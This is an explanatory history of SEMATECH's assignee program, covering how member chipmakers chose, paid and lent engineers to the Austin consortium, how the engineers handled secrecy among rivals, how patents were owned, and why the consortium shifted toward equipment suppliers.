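# SEMATECH's assignee program and how member firms absorbed the consortium's results

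## What SEMATECH was and why it borrowed its staff

SEMATECH, short for Semiconductor Manufacturing Technology, was a research consortium that 14 American chipmakers formed in 1987 with money from the US Department of Defense. It aimed to improve how its members made chips, at a time when Japanese firms were taking their market. It ran a research factory in Austin, Texas, and the members lent it half or more of the engineers and technical managers who worked there, usually for two years at a time. SEMATECH called these people assignees. They did research with engineers from rival firms and then returned to their employers, which hoped to use what they had learned.

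### The lost market

In 1975 American-owned firms made three-quarters of the world's integrated circuits, or chips. By 1986 their share had fallen to 55 percent, while the Japanese share had grown from 15 percent to 40, according to *The Benefits and Risks of Federal Funding for Sematech* (Webre 1987), a study for the Congressional Budget Office. Those figures include companies such as IBM that made chips for their own computers. Among "merchant" firms, which make chips to sell, the American share fell from 57 percent in 1981 to 43 percent in 1986, according to *SEMATECH Progress and Prospects* (Mayer 1989). By then only two American merchant firms still made DRAMs, the standard memory chips in computers.

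A worldwide slump caused some of the American industry's trouble. World chip production fell by 13 percent between 1984 and 1985 and American production by 19 percent, so Webre attributed about two-thirds of the American drop to weak demand worldwide. But a slump that hits every producer equally doesn't change market shares, and the American share was already falling before 1985. By Mayer's figures, Japanese firms also spent over 30 percent of their sales on plant and equipment from 1982 to 1986, while American merchant firms spent about 15 percent.

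American firms were good at designing chips but worse at making them, and yield, the percentage of chips that work, showed this most clearly. A factory builds hundreds of copies of a chip at once on a wafer, a thin disk of silicon, in more than 100 steps. It can't tell which copies work until near the end, after paying for nearly all the processing. Early in the production of a complex chip, yield can be as low as 10 or 15 percent, Mayer wrote, and it climbs to 80 percent or more as the factory gains experience. For the same processing bill, a wafer with 200 chips produces 30 good ones at 15 percent yield and 160 at 80 percent, so each good chip costs less than a fifth as much at the higher yield.

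Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, described the gap with Japan in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience*, the record of a symposium session on SEMATECH. American production lines finished 80 to 90 percent of the wafers they started, while Japanese lines finished 98 percent. Japanese plants also got considerably more working chips from each finished wafer, and they turned out two to three times as many wafers in the same time with the same equipment. Moore was recalling the industry's own comparisons years later, so the size of the gap is less certain than the fact that Japan was ahead.

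### Fourteen rivals and the Defense Department

Webre argued that individual firms did not pay for better manufacturing on their own, despite its value, because they would have kept too little of the benefit. Competitors can adopt an improved manufacturing method fairly easily, whereas a new proprietary chip design gives its owner a head start, so American firms put their research money into designs. Webre estimated that chipmakers spent only $200 million to $300 million a year on research into manufacturing technology, and that the companies that built their equipment spent another $500 million.

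Japan's government had already tried to get around this problem in the late 1970s by putting seed money into a joint research project on manufacturing very dense chips, and SEMATECH's planners modeled the consortium on that project. American law had recently become more favorable to joint research. *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) explains that the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 gave registered research consortia a partial exemption from antitrust rules. Joining SEMATECH was still an odd step for these companies. Moore recalled an industry of very independent firms that wanted the government only as a customer.

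The Defense Department joined because American military strategy relied on better electronics, and a task force of the department's science board had found Japanese firms ahead in 12 of 25 semiconductor products and processes and American firms ahead in 5. In December 1987 Congress authorized the department to take part. It appropriated $100 million for each of the first two fiscal years and required the members to supply at least half of the operating budget of about $200 million a year. These figures come from *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989), the first in a series of reviews by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress.

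The 14 members were IBM, AT&T, Intel, Motorola, Texas Instruments, Hewlett-Packard, Digital Equipment, National Semiconductor, Advanced Micro Devices, Micron, LSI Logic, Harris, Rockwell and NCR. GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992) estimates that together they had about 80 percent of American chipmaking capacity. Their businesses were quite different. IBM and Digital Equipment made computers and needed chips for them, while Intel and Micron made their money selling chips.

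Irwin and Klenow (1996) report in *High-tech R&D subsidies* that each member owed 1 percent of its semiconductor sales a year, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. These limits favored big firms, since a company with $20 million in sales would have paid 5 percent of them and one with $3 billion would have paid half a percent. Executives at smaller chipmakers such as Cypress Semiconductor said they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year or more. Flamm and Wang give the same formula as the one originally approved, but add that SEMATECH does not appear to have made its dues public, so later payments may have differed. Members committed to four years of full funding and had to give two years' notice before leaving. A firm's dues largely determined how many technical employees it could send to Austin.

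Every member had a representative on SEMATECH's Board of Directors and another on its Executive Technical Advisory Board, a group of senior technical executives who helped set projects and review their progress. The Defense Department was also represented on both boards, as was SEMI/SEMATECH, an association of American suppliers of chipmaking equipment and materials. Below these two boards, 14 technical advisory boards on subjects such as yield management typically met four times a year.

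DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, was the government's main overseer of SEMATECH. It approved the consortium's operating plans, and its program manager attended Board of Directors meetings without a vote. SEMATECH's chief administrative officer told GAO that DARPA had improved the planning without trying to micromanage the consortium or steer it toward weapons research. Congress had also created an Advisory Council of officials and business leaders, but the council still had not met in late 1989 because the Secretary of Defense had not sent the President the names of its industry members. Commerce Department staff wrote the council's first annual report, the one by Mayer.

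### A factory that could not sell chips

SEMATECH confined itself to precompetitive research, meaning work on shared tools, methods and standards that rivals are willing to do together because it does not decide who wins a sale. Such research includes ways of keeping dust off a wafer, but not the design of next year's processor. The by-laws prohibited any discussion of how individual members developed, marketed or priced their own products.

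SEMATECH's work centered on a fab, which is a factory, or a research line built like one, that makes chips on silicon wafers. Manufacturing research needs a fab because many problems appear only when a whole sequence of machines is running. SEMATECH's first two test products were memory chips that AT&T and IBM already knew how to make, so its engineers could concentrate on the machines and the process. Planners expected hundreds of wafers a day in Austin, compared with thousands at IBM's plant for the same type of memory chip.

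The charter also barred SEMATECH from selling any chips it made, so a method that raised yield in Austin had commercial value only if a member firm made it work in its own factory, with its own machines and products. A company that develops a better process can order its plants to adopt it, but SEMATECH had no authority over its members' plants. It could finish every project on schedule without changing how its members made chips.

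Early on, Mayer listed among the consortium's problems the need to get technology to members with "diverse needs and absorptive capabilities". IBM was already producing a generation of memory chips that most American merchant firms had yet to reach, so the same result could be already known to one member and too advanced for another to use.

SEMATECH also could not share everything it learned on paper. It could send out blueprints and machine settings, but much of what raises yield is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing and cannot fully write down. An engineer who has spent a year with an unreliable etching machine may recognize trouble from small signs that aren't in any manual. The simplest way to get that knowledge into a member's factory is to send the engineer there.

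### Borrowed engineers

This was the main reason for the assignee program. An assignee was an employee of a member firm who worked at SEMATECH for a fixed term and whom the firm expected back. Direct hires were SEMATECH's own employees. They normally filled the jobs in finance, law, communications and human resources, which involved little technology that an assignee could take back to a member firm. Both assignees and direct hires held engineering and management jobs in the technical divisions.

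SEMATECH's managers aimed to fill half of the technical jobs with assignees. At the end of September 1989, GAO counted assignees in 181 positions in the operating divisions, or 51 percent. Three years later, GAO put their share of the technical staff at about 60 percent. Irwin and Klenow put the number of assignees at about 220 out of 400, and report that stays ranged from 6 to 30 months, though two years was usual.

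Borrowing staff had other advantages. SEMATECH grew from 40 staff to 400 during 1988, and it would probably have struggled to hire that many experienced chip engineers so quickly on the open market. Assignees also knew their own companies' factories, so they could judge whether a result was likely to be useful there.

In return, member firms that were losing ground in manufacturing had to give up people who were good at it and send them to work beside competitors. Moore thought it important that the industry had agreed, for the first time, to put "quality people" into a partnership with the government. Whether the firms got enough back depended on whom they sent, how freely those people could work with rivals, and what the firms did with them afterwards.

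### From Austin to Albany

In September 1986, the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade group, created a task force to plan the consortium. A start-up team began work in Santa Clara, California, in March 1987, and SEMATECH incorporated that August. Irwin and Klenow count 14 founding members, while Flamm and Wang count 13 charter members in 1987 and 14 members in 1988. After inviting bids from the states, SEMATECH chose Austin in January 1988. Texas, through its state university, provided the land and an office building and partly converted a warehouse into the fab. The fab officially opened on November 15, 1988.

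In 1989 the consortium shifted its emphasis from manufacturing processes toward helping American equipment suppliers, and by early 1993 departures had cut the membership to 11. Congress had first planned to fund SEMATECH for five years, but the funding lasted longer and came to about $850 million by Moore's figure. In mid-1994 SEMATECH announced that it would stop taking federal money. The payments probably ended in fiscal 1996, the date Flamm and Wang give looking back. Irwin and Klenow, writing beforehand, expected them to run until about fiscal 1997, but the earlier date fits the statement in DARPA's *SEMATECH*, a page of the agency's history, that the consortium was managing without annual government funding in 1997.

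SEMATECH lifted its ban on foreign members in stages. In 1988 it had turned away Japanese interest. Flamm and Wang name the chipmaker NEC, while Irwin and Klenow name Hitachi's American subsidiary. In 1995 SEMATECH decided to work with foreign companies on equipment for larger, 300-millimeter wafers, through a subsidiary that gasworld's *SEMATECH Celebrates 25 Years* identifies as the International 300 mm Initiative. International SEMATECH followed, with a planned start on April 2, 1998. *Globalization to be reality at SEMATECH* (Dunn, 1998) reports that it brought together the ten remaining American members with Hyundai, Philips, SGS-Thomson, Siemens and Taiwan's TSMC. The original SEMATECH restructured itself into the international body in 1999.

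The move to Albany, New York, also took several years. It began in 2002 with a research program on 300-millimeter wafers, for which the state put up $210 million and the consortium and its members $193 million, according to NY CREATES's *International SEMATECH announces it will establish its next generation 300 millimeter computer*. In 2007 SEMATECH agreed to put its headquarters there too.

Almost all the evidence about assignees dates from 1988 to 1993. The Advisory Council reported in 1989 and again in *SEMATECH 1990* (Mayer 1990). GAO covered the subject in its 1989 audit, in *Federal Research* (1991), which reviewed how technology reached the members, and in its 1992 report, which draws on interviews with 19 of the 79 assignees who went home between June 1990 and May 1991. In those years the consortium was all-American, the government paid half its costs, and its members agreed on who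 their competitors were. There is very little evidence about how the assignee program worked after the subsidy ended and foreign firms joined.

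## How assignees were chosen, paid and placed

To fill a vacancy in Austin with an assignee, a SEMATECH manager completed a requisition form listing the job's title, duties, and required education, experience and skills. Once management and the finance office had approved the form, SEMATECH sent it to the member firms, which looked for candidates among their own staff. SEMATECH's employment manager described this procedure to GAO in 1989. GAO also interviewed four "senior resident assignees", upper-level managers on loan from firms that together supplied about 44 percent of the assignees.

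### From vacancy to job

Some firms announced SEMATECH jobs internally, just as they announced their own openings. Firms also used screening panels or asked their assignees already in Austin to suggest colleagues. SEMATECH recruited in batches during set "recruiting windows". Its managers read the résumés, chose whom to interview, and met after the interviews to decide where each person would fit best. Some of these managers were assignees themselves, so an engineer from one chipmaker could face an interviewer from a rival.

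SEMATECH wanted people with 5 to 10 years of directly related experience who ranked in the top 10 to 15 percent of their field. They also had to have a reputation for good work and be able to adapt to a consortium. One of the four senior assignees told GAO that his own firm looked for superior performance ratings, the technical respect of colleagues, flexibility, and enough time with the company, generally five years, to have built a network there. SEMATECH's own criteria did not include time with the company, but it matters for bringing results home. An engineer who returns with a better way to clean wafers has to know the people who run the cleaning step at each plant and have their trust.

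The same firm screened seven applicants for every one it sent to Austin for interviews. The other three firms also screened applicants and looked for similar qualities, but the ratio comes from one manager at one company. This firm had people to choose from, but the ratio doesn't measure how good they were, because the firm's strongest engineers may never have applied.

After that, SEMATECH did little filtering of its own, so in practice the home firms did most of the choosing. The employment manager said SEMATECH had rejected only "a handful" of applicants, while about 10 percent of applicants turned SEMATECH down. Some of them, or their spouses, did not want to move, and some had not understood what SEMATECH was for until they visited. Others got a better job offer from their own company, which suggests that a firm could still keep a valued engineer at the end of the process by offering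 a promotion.

SEMATECH also could not easily be selective, because it was filling hundreds of jobs in 1988 while still working out its program. Mayer wrote in 1990 that rapid staffing and program changes had left some assignees in early 1989 with jobs that did not match their expectations. SEMATECH then drew up a rotation schedule for assignees and began to staff by project, which clarified the skills each job needed. One senior assignee told GAO that his company had become better at screening as the jobs became better defined. Of the first 41 assignees to leave, three returned to their firms because they did not fit in at SEMATECH.

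SEMATECH chose assignees for their technical skill, and its published profile did not list budgeting skills as a requirement. *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, a paper by Thomas Howell and Charles Wessner for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that most assignees had little experience of forecasting costs, running project budgets or fitting a project into a larger plan. Some also pushed pet projects from their own companies that had little to do with SEMATECH's research strategy. In response, SEMATECH set up an investment council of senior managers, which reviewed every project before approving it.

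### Pay and places

Assignees stayed on their home firms' payrolls, and SEMATECH reimbursed the firms for their salaries. Because the members and the government split SEMATECH's costs, part of that money came from the firms' own dues. Both sides guarded the salary figures closely, understandably, since competitors working in the same building might want to hire one another's engineers. According to GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992), SEMATECH's labor costs for 1988 to 1992 were $185 million, or 19 percent of its spending. That sum covers direct hires as well as assignees, and the 1992 portion is a budgeted amount.

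A firm owed those dues whether or not it filled its places, so sending one more engineer cost it little in cash. But it lost two years of that engineer's work, which was a bigger loss if the engineer was good. A firm that sent someone mediocre would have lost little and had the salary repaid as well. The payment system therefore encouraged firms to fill their places, but not with their best people. Any reward for sending a strong engineer had to come later, from what the engineer brought back.

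Some firms passed part of their costs on to the government, which was already helping to fund SEMATECH. Five of the 13 companies that answered GAO's questions in 1992 had included some of their SEMATECH contributions or assignee costs in the overhead they charged to federal contracts. The amounts seem to have been small, and the largest estimate was $2.4 million over five years. One of the five said it could charge only its assignees' merit and performance awards this way, which suggests that it kept rewarding its engineers while they worked for SEMATECH.

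The number of assignees varied widely between firms because it roughly followed their dues. In September 1989, firms had between 3 and 27 assignees each. By March 1991 the range was 2 to 38, according to GAO's *SEMATECH's Efforts to Develop and Transfer Manufacturing Technology* (1991). Every member had one vote on the Board of Directors, which SEMATECH described as a protection for small firms. But the firm with 38 assignees had almost a fifth of all those in the operating divisions. SEMATECH had 54 research projects under way in early 1991, and a firm with two assignees in Austin could have had people working on only a few of them.

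### The no-hire rule

SEMATECH promised not to hire an assignee permanently unless the home firm agreed. It told GAO that hiring assignees away would make firms reluctant to send high-quality people and would weaken the transfer of technology to the members.

The rule against SEMATECH keeping assignees protected the firms that sent their best people. SEMATECH had two years to find out which assignees were excellent, and it would most have wanted to keep those. Without the rule, a firm that expected this would have held back its strongest engineers and sent people it needed less. The rule could not stop an assignee from resigning to work somewhere else.

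The second reason is that the program was meant to bring hands-on knowledge back to the home firms' factories, and an engineer who stayed in Austin could not do that. SEMATECH would have taken a trained employee from the company that was supposed to benefit.

The drawback of the two-year rule was that SEMATECH kept losing experienced people and had to train their replacements. The rule also made assignees more dependent on their employers, since they could not count on a permanent job in Austin if their home firm had nothing good to offer them. SEMATECH's chief administrative officer told GAO that the consortium would keep attracting good people as long as engineers thought a job there would help their careers, and that in the long run this would depend on the jobs returning assignees got. When designing the program, SEMATECH had asked another semiconductor consortium what it had learned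 from using assignees.

### How many came

SEMATECH got far fewer assignees than it had planned. Mayer reported that its operating plan for 1989 called for a full-time staff of 650 by that December, made up of 400 assignees on two-year terms, 200 permanent employees and 50 contract staff. At the end of September 1989 it had 197 assignees, about half the planned number, including the 181 in the operating divisions.

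The total hardly grew after that. In 1991 SEMATECH had a workforce of 716, with 219 assignees and 497 direct hires, according to GAO. Assignees made up less than a third of the workforce, but in March 1991 they held 212 of the 336 management and technical jobs in the operating divisions, or 63 percent, up from 51 percent in September 1989.

That rise came more from a fall in direct hires than from an increase in assignees. The 1989 figures imply that the operating divisions had about 355 positions, with direct hires in about 174 of them. By March 1991 direct hires held 124 such positions, a drop of 50, while the number of assignees had risen by 31. GAO described the positions slightly differently in the two years, so part of the change may come from how it counted them.

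The shortfall of 200 assignees has at least two possible explanations. Member firms may have been unwilling to part with so many engineers, or SEMATECH may have needed fewer people in Austin after it shifted toward equipment suppliers in 1989. The second explanation probably accounts for a good part of the gap, because SEMATECH still met its goal of filling half of the technical jobs with assignees. The seven company executives whom GAO interviewed for its 1991 fact sheet also thought the mix of assignees and permanent employees was about right.

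### Did firms send their best people?

Mayer saw the contribution of able staff as the main sign of a member's commitment, and in 1989 he was unsure that firms would keep sending such people. Those on fast career tracks might not want to spend two years in Austin, away from the politics and opportunities of their own companies. He thought member firms might have to change how they evaluated and rewarded staff.

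Three SEMATECH officers, including the senior vice president for administration, were more confident. They told Mayer in October 1988 that they had no trouble recruiting people who were "among the best" in their home companies. They had met the engineers who came, but had no obvious way of knowing whom the firms had kept. They also had a reason to be upbeat, since Mayer was writing for a council that would advise on whether federal funding should continue.

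GAO did the only check that went beyond asking people for their opinions. It picked 20 assignees at random and looked in their personnel files for the forms that SEMATECH managers had filled in after interviewing them. Managers could rate a candidate "outstanding", "acceptable", "unacceptable", or "not appropriate for the job". Ten assignees had at least one "outstanding" rating, and six had at least one "acceptable" but no "outstanding". The other four files had no form because SEMATECH had hired those people before it started keeping the forms in personnel files.

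Ten of the 16 assignees with ratings had greatly impressed at least one interviewer. This is decent evidence that SEMATECH was getting capable people, but the sample is tiny. If the 16 were typical, the share of all assignees rated "outstanding" could have been anywhere from about 35 to 85 percent. The standard was also fairly generous, since one enthusiastic interviewer was enough to put someone in the top group. And the interviewers were judging whether a person suited a job at SEMATECH, not how that person compared with colleagues who had stayed at the home firm, which is the more relevant question here.

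Of the six people in the files without an "outstanding" rating, five had joined in late 1988 or January 1989, when SEMATECH was expanding fastest. Just before then, its officers had told Mayer that recruiting good people was no problem. The numbers are too small to prove that the rush lowered standards, but they fit Mayer's later account of poorly matched assignees in early 1989.

For its 1991 fact sheet, GAO interviewed seven members of the Executive Technical Advisory Board, from Advanced Micro Devices, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel, LSI Logic, National Semiconductor and Texas Instruments. Five rated the quality of assignees as "high" or "very high". The other two would discuss only their own companies' assignees, whom they rated as "high".

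These executives were unusually well placed to judge the assignees because they knew both SEMATECH's projects and their own engineers. But they were partly judging their own companies, and any who called the assignees mediocre would have been criticizing either a competitor or their own firm a few months before Congress was due to debate more money for SEMATECH. GAO had chosen the seven partly to cover different kinds and sizes of business and partly by availability, and it had not yet interviewed the other half of the board. It also asked about the quality of assignees "in relation to the tasks to be performed", and an engineer can be very good for a task without being one of the best in the company.

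That October, the Los Angeles Times' *Chip-Making Partnership Suffering Growing Pains* made the opposite claim. It listed among SEMATECH's early problems that the member companies "would not commit their best engineers to the collective effort". It also reported that the members were spending far more on their own manufacturing research than SEMATECH was. That would have given them a reason to keep their best process engineers, who would have been most valuable on their own programs.

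The newspaper article gives no source for its claim about engineers. It names no company and describes no case to support it, so readers can't tell whether the claim came from someone who had seen the staffing decisions or from general industry talk. The harshest critic it quotes, T. J. Rodgers of Cypress Semiconductor, ran a firm that had never joined the consortium and would have had little direct knowledge of whom the members sent. However, the newspaper had no federal grant at stake, and its reporter had talked to people on several sides, including executives at member firms and at companies outside the consortium.

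The Los Angeles Times reported that some industry executives admitted in private that SEMATECH had not produced much for its money, but were reluctant to say so in public. That is a good reason to discount the praise that GAO heard. GAO did not attach names to the ratings, but it published the list of the seven companies, and executives who were careful with reporters were probably careful with government auditors too.

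More than thirty years later, Howell and Wessner, writing for CSIS, sided with the executives. They wrote that many members sent their most talented engineers, which was a hard sacrifice, particularly for smaller firms. Companies did so, they said, because they wanted full value from their dues and because SEMATECH's first two chief executives, Robert Noyce and William Spencer, cajoled them. Howell and Wessner had hindsight and a detailed history of the consortium by Larry Browning and Judy Shetler, but they also wanted a new national chip research center to copy SEMATECH's use of assignees. Their account leaves some room for doubt, because Noyce and Spencer would not have needed to cajole firms already eager to send their best people.

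Some of this disagreement is about what "best" means. A large chipmaker with 1,000 process engineers whose abilities are typical of the field would have 100 to 150 who met SEMATECH's standard of the top 10 to 15 percent. It could send 38 of them to Austin and still keep its 60 strongest engineers at home. SEMATECH's managers would be pleased with the people they got, and a reporter could still truthfully write that the company had held back its best. A small firm with 50 such engineers would have only five to eight who met the standard, so sending even two would hurt the firm.

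Members probably sent mostly good engineers, but not always the ones they valued most. GAO's files and interviews make it hard to believe that firms used SEMATECH to get rid of weak engineers. The Los Angeles Times' claim is most plausible for the hiring rush of 1988 and early 1989, and for large firms with big research programs of their own. Settling the matter would require comparing the assignees' performance ratings at their home firms with those of colleagues who stayed. The firms had those ratings, but neither GAO nor the Los Angeles Times published such a comparison.

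## Working beside competitors: secrecy, trust and ownership of results

Assignees in Austin had to decide how much to tell colleagues who worked for their employers' competitors. One engineer told William Spencer, who became SEMATECH's chief executive in 1990, that her company had told her to "listen, don't talk, and lock your file cabinet." Spencer was still telling the story around 2010, according to the National Academies' *A Lesson About Precompetitive Collaboration*. This is one engineer's experience, and Spencer arrived after the first two years, but the same account describes the early staff in general as wary of one another.

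The rule that engineers should only listen made sense for any single company, because they would bring home other firms' knowledge and give none away. The National Academies note that firms join research consortia partly to monitor what their rivals can do. But if all 14 members had given the same instruction, their engineers would have had nothing to listen to. Even asking for help was risky, because an engineer who asked whether anyone else had trouble with a certain etching machine revealed that her own plant did.

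### How people began to talk

Browning, Beyer and Shetler (1995), in *Building Cooperation in a Competitive Industry*, tried to explain how people got past this. They observed SEMATECH at work, interviewed participants and read its records. Using a method called grounded theory, they sorted this material into categories and built an explanation from them, instead of testing a hypothesis chosen beforehand. Their three categories were the disorder and ambiguity of the early period, the growth of a "moral community", and the structure that emerged as people cooperated more.

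Other accounts also describe disorder at SEMATECH. It grew tenfold in 1988 while its members still disagreed about its purpose. Gordon Moore of Intel recalled at the National Research Council symposium that some members expected to receive the next generation of chipmaking technology, while others expected joint research on manufacturing. He also said that SEMATECH lacked full-time leadership at first.

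Browning and colleagues used "moral community" to mean one in which people and firms contributed to the industry without expecting an immediate or specific return. Trading secrets, by contrast, is awkward because neither side can judge what a secret is worth until the other has revealed it. An engineer who answered a rival's question in Austin was promised nothing definite, but during her two years in the same building, someone from a third company might well answer hers. This probably helps explain why long stays were useful, although it doesn't explain why anyone spoke first.

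The later structure included new habits and rules that made cooperation more routine. *The Structuring of Shared Voluntary Standards in the US Semiconductor Industry* (Browning and Beyer, 1998) follows up one part of that structure, the standards that participants developed together and adopted voluntarily. SEMATECH also developed common methods for testing and improving equipment. One member told GAO that the industry would not have adopted such standards if the companies had kept acting alone.

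The 1995 study examines one successful consortium from the inside, which limits what it can prove. Browning and his colleagues had no consortium where cooperation failed to compare it with, so they couldn't separate the effect of a moral community from that of the Japanese threat or $100 million a year in federal money. People who had volunteered to work with rivals were also probably more cooperative than the colleagues they left behind. Researchers in Austin would have seen less of the managers and lawyers at the member firms who decided what engineers must not say. Nor were Browning and his colleagues complete outsiders, since they worked at the University of Texas, which leased SEMATECH its site and shared in one of the research centers it funded.

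### Similar secrets and private recipes

GAO reported in 1992 that when members talked, they often learned that they "were protecting similar trade secrets" and had similar manufacturing problems. They could then compare which fixes had worked and which had failed. Several members called this forum one of SEMATECH's most important contributions.

Companies gained nothing by keeping secrets their rivals already knew, but they couldn't tell which secrets those were while everyone kept quiet. Moore recalled that companies discovered they were pursuing "essentially the same set of problems". Their own research became more efficient, he said, because they duplicated less work and tried fewer approaches that led nowhere.

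GAO did not list or count the secrets, so nobody can say how many of them the members' competitors already knew. *Technology Roadmaps for Compound Semiconductors* reports that before the mid-1980s most makers of standard silicon chips assumed that over half of what they knew was proprietary, while from the late 1980s most found that over half could be shared. A company can't really measure such fractions, so these figures are better evidence of a change in attitude than of how much firms shared. Still, Moore, Spencer and the members who spoke to GAO agree that companies had spent years guarding secrets that their competitors also knew.

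Firms kept their manufacturing recipes private. AT&T lent SEMATECH the process for one of its SRAMs, a type of memory chip, along with temporary staff from two of its plants and partly processed wafers to get the line started. SEMATECH completed the first of these chips made entirely in Austin in March 1989, three days ahead of schedule. But AT&T considered the technology proprietary, so SEMATECH could not give other members the process flow data, roughly the recipe of steps and settings. This left SEMATECH with little reason to improve the line further. Its chief operating officer told GAO in 1989 that members would not benefit from further improvements in the yield because they could not receive the data.

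SEMATECH tried to avoid the same trouble with the next generation of chips. In May 1989 it gave Hewlett-Packard a contract to develop the test devices, and it planned to transfer the resulting technology, including process flow data, to every member.

The secrets that companies found they had in common were probably a different kind of knowledge from the processes they still refused to share. Suppose that two chipmakers each know that a popular machine sheds particles onto wafers, and each keeps quiet about it. Once they realize they are hiding the same thing, they lose nothing by discussing the machine. But if one of them has also found a sequence of temperatures and timings that gives it a much better yield, that sequence is still worth money, and its engineers will still keep it secret.

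### Who owned the results

The participation agreement that committed each member to four years of funding also set out policies for handling proprietary information and intellectual property.

The companies also needed to know that talking to each other was legal. Federal antitrust policy was hostile to joint research by industrial firms through much of the 1960s and 1970s, according to *Collaborative R&D* in Issues in Science and Technology. The Justice Department softened its guidelines in 1980, and the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 went further. Winners of private antitrust suits can normally collect three times their damages, but the Act removed the tripling for firms that registered a joint venture with the department.

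The law made it much cheaper to lose a lawsuit over joint research, but it did not allow competitors to fix prices or divide up customers. American firms registered 575 research ventures from 1985 through 1994, most of them focused on processes. Moore said that antitrust fears had previously kept chipmakers from talking about their work except at certain conferences. Rival AI companies could have the same worry if they did safety research together. The law was already three years old when SEMATECH began, yet engineers still arrived with orders to keep quiet, so legal permission was evidently not enough to make them talk.

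SEMATECH's patent policy was fairly generous to the home firms. "Generally, ownership follows inventorship," its general counsel, Bob Falstad, said in *Sematech's burgeoning patents may be future revenue generator* (Dunn, 1997). If an assignee invented something in Austin, the home firm owned the patent, while SEMATECH owned its own employees' inventions. Every member got a royalty-free license in either case. The home firm could license its patent to others, but not in a way that shut out fellow members.

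Under Falstad's rule, a firm kept the patents on what its engineers invented in Austin and could try to earn royalties from outsiders. This removed one reason to keep inventive engineers at home. If SEMATECH had owned everything invented there, a firm would have given up the patents from each engineer's two years in Austin. But a firm couldn't use its patents against another member, so it still had good reason not to send an engineer it expected to invent something decisive.

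Patents covered only a small part of what people learned. By the start of 1997 SEMATECH had about 70 patents and was filing about 15 applications a year. Researchers had reported 72 inventions in 1994, the peak year. In the latest year they reported about 30, and about a third of those went into the filing process. Before filing, SEMATECH considered, among other things, whether it could detect someone else using the invention. Detection is a serious problem for manufacturing methods, since a rival can use them unseen inside its own plant. SEMATECH had used its patents only defensively, to keep others from stopping it or its members from using technology they had paid for.

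According to Irwin and Klenow, SEMATECH originally licensed its knowledge only to members for two years. After that, other American firms could license it for a nominal royalty. Suppliers that developed equipment with SEMATECH's help could not sell that equipment to nonmembers for a year. SEMATECH later dropped the two-year rule, and in 1991 it replaced the sales ban with a right for members to order and receive new equipment first. Irwin and Klenow put members' head start under this arrangement at six to nine months.

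Suppliers had a strong case against the ban. According to GAO, Japan bought 42 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment in 1991, so a year without Japanese customers could badly damage a small company. SEMATECH was meant to help its members by strengthening these suppliers. The ban gave members exclusive access to the suppliers' machines, but it could put some of them out of business before they built the next ones.

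### From making chips to improving machines

By then equipment had become the consortium's main business. SEMATECH had planned to spend more than 80 percent of its budget internally, building and running its fab and working with selected suppliers. DARPA doubted the plan, and before releasing any money in 1988 it got SEMATECH to commit at least 20 percent of the budget to outside research. In early 1989, SEMATECH began to change this plan.

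Benzmiller (2011), in *Assessing the Success of Dual Use Programs*, dates the change in objectives to February 1989. That month the Executive Technical Advisory Board approved a plan to make only the later layers of IBM's memory chip in Austin. In May SEMATECH reorganized its technical divisions around project teams of people from different companies and specialties. The chief operating officer told GAO that under the new arrangement SEMATECH would put less emphasis on making wafers from start to finish, because members already did that themselves.

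SEMATECH's budget shifted quickly toward projects with equipment makers. Irwin and Klenow, citing press accounts, report that these projects received under $30 million in 1989 and about $130 million in 1991, or about 56 percent of that year's $233 million budget. GAO says 48 percent of the 1991 budget went to outside research, and the Los Angeles Times reports over 60 percent for equipment programs. These sources define the spending somewhat differently, but all describe a very different organization from the one in the original plan. SEMATECH also cut its purchases of equipment for its own production lines from $119 million in 1989 to $45 million in 1990.

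Grindley, Mowery and Silverman (1994) argue in *SEMATECH and collaborative research* that the change gave the consortium more modest goals but produced significant tangible results. In their account, the original aim of developing next-generation manufacturing technology proved hard to achieve, so SEMATECH turned to generic technology, which many firms can use whatever chips they make, and to the health of the equipment industry. Grindley had written about SEMATECH with Spencer the year before, so this favorable verdict comes partly from someone close to its management. That closeness also makes the admission that the first plan was too ambitious more convincing.

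Chipmakers were reluctant to show one another process technologies that were critical to their success in the market. *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998) gives this reluctance as the main reason SEMATECH shifted toward working with suppliers. That work was easier because a chipmaker and the company that builds its etching machines don't sell competing products. The case of the AT&T process supports this explanation well, since GAO recorded the problem in 1989, while SEMATECH was changing direction.

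American equipment makers were in serious decline. In 1980 the nine largest were all American, but by 1990 four of the top five were Japanese, according to the Los Angeles Times. An internal SEMATECH study found that members planned to buy less than 40 percent of the equipment for their advanced fabs from American suppliers. GAO names this study as the reason for the 1989 refocus, because such low orders threatened the suppliers' survival. The Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH's *A Report to Congress* describes 1989 as a year of new strength for American chipmakers and continued weakness for their suppliers.

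Members had reason to worry that Japanese chipmakers might get the best machines first if those machines came only from Japan. In 1991 SEMATECH joined a senator in accusing Japanese companies of withholding their best production technology from American chipmakers, although the Los Angeles Times thought the evidence was sketchy.

The fab was also expensive and did not do what its planners had hoped. Moore said that SEMATECH discovered it could do little to improve manufacturing without running a line at full volume. But that would have produced large numbers of chips that its charter did not allow it to sell. Bill George, a Motorola executive who became chief operating officer in 1991, carried a notebook with a page headed "Reasons we should have a fab". He seriously considered closing the fab but kept it, without the capacity for volume production. He told the Los Angeles Times that making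 products in Austin was very costly and did not lead to direct transfer of technology to the members. In 1992 SEMATECH was using only about 60 percent of the fab's capacity, and GAO suggested that a cheaper one, built to test individual machines and processes, might have been enough.

These explanations are largely complementary. The refusal to share recipes made process research in Austin less useful, and the suppliers' weakness gave SEMATECH a more urgent use for its money. The cost of the fab would have mattered less if members could have used everything they learned in it. Ham and colleagues are probably right that secrecy was the deeper problem, because healthy American suppliers would not have made AT&T's process any easier to share. But secrecy alone doesn't explain why SEMATECH chose equipment over, say, more university research.

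### What an assignee could now bring home

Under the original plan, an assignee would have worked on a complete production line and learned how its many steps affect one another. This tacit knowledge was valuable, but it was close to what companies most wanted to hide. It was also hard to transfer. Ham and colleagues note that engineers often master individual steps by experiment and find them hard to repeat on different machines or in a different plant.

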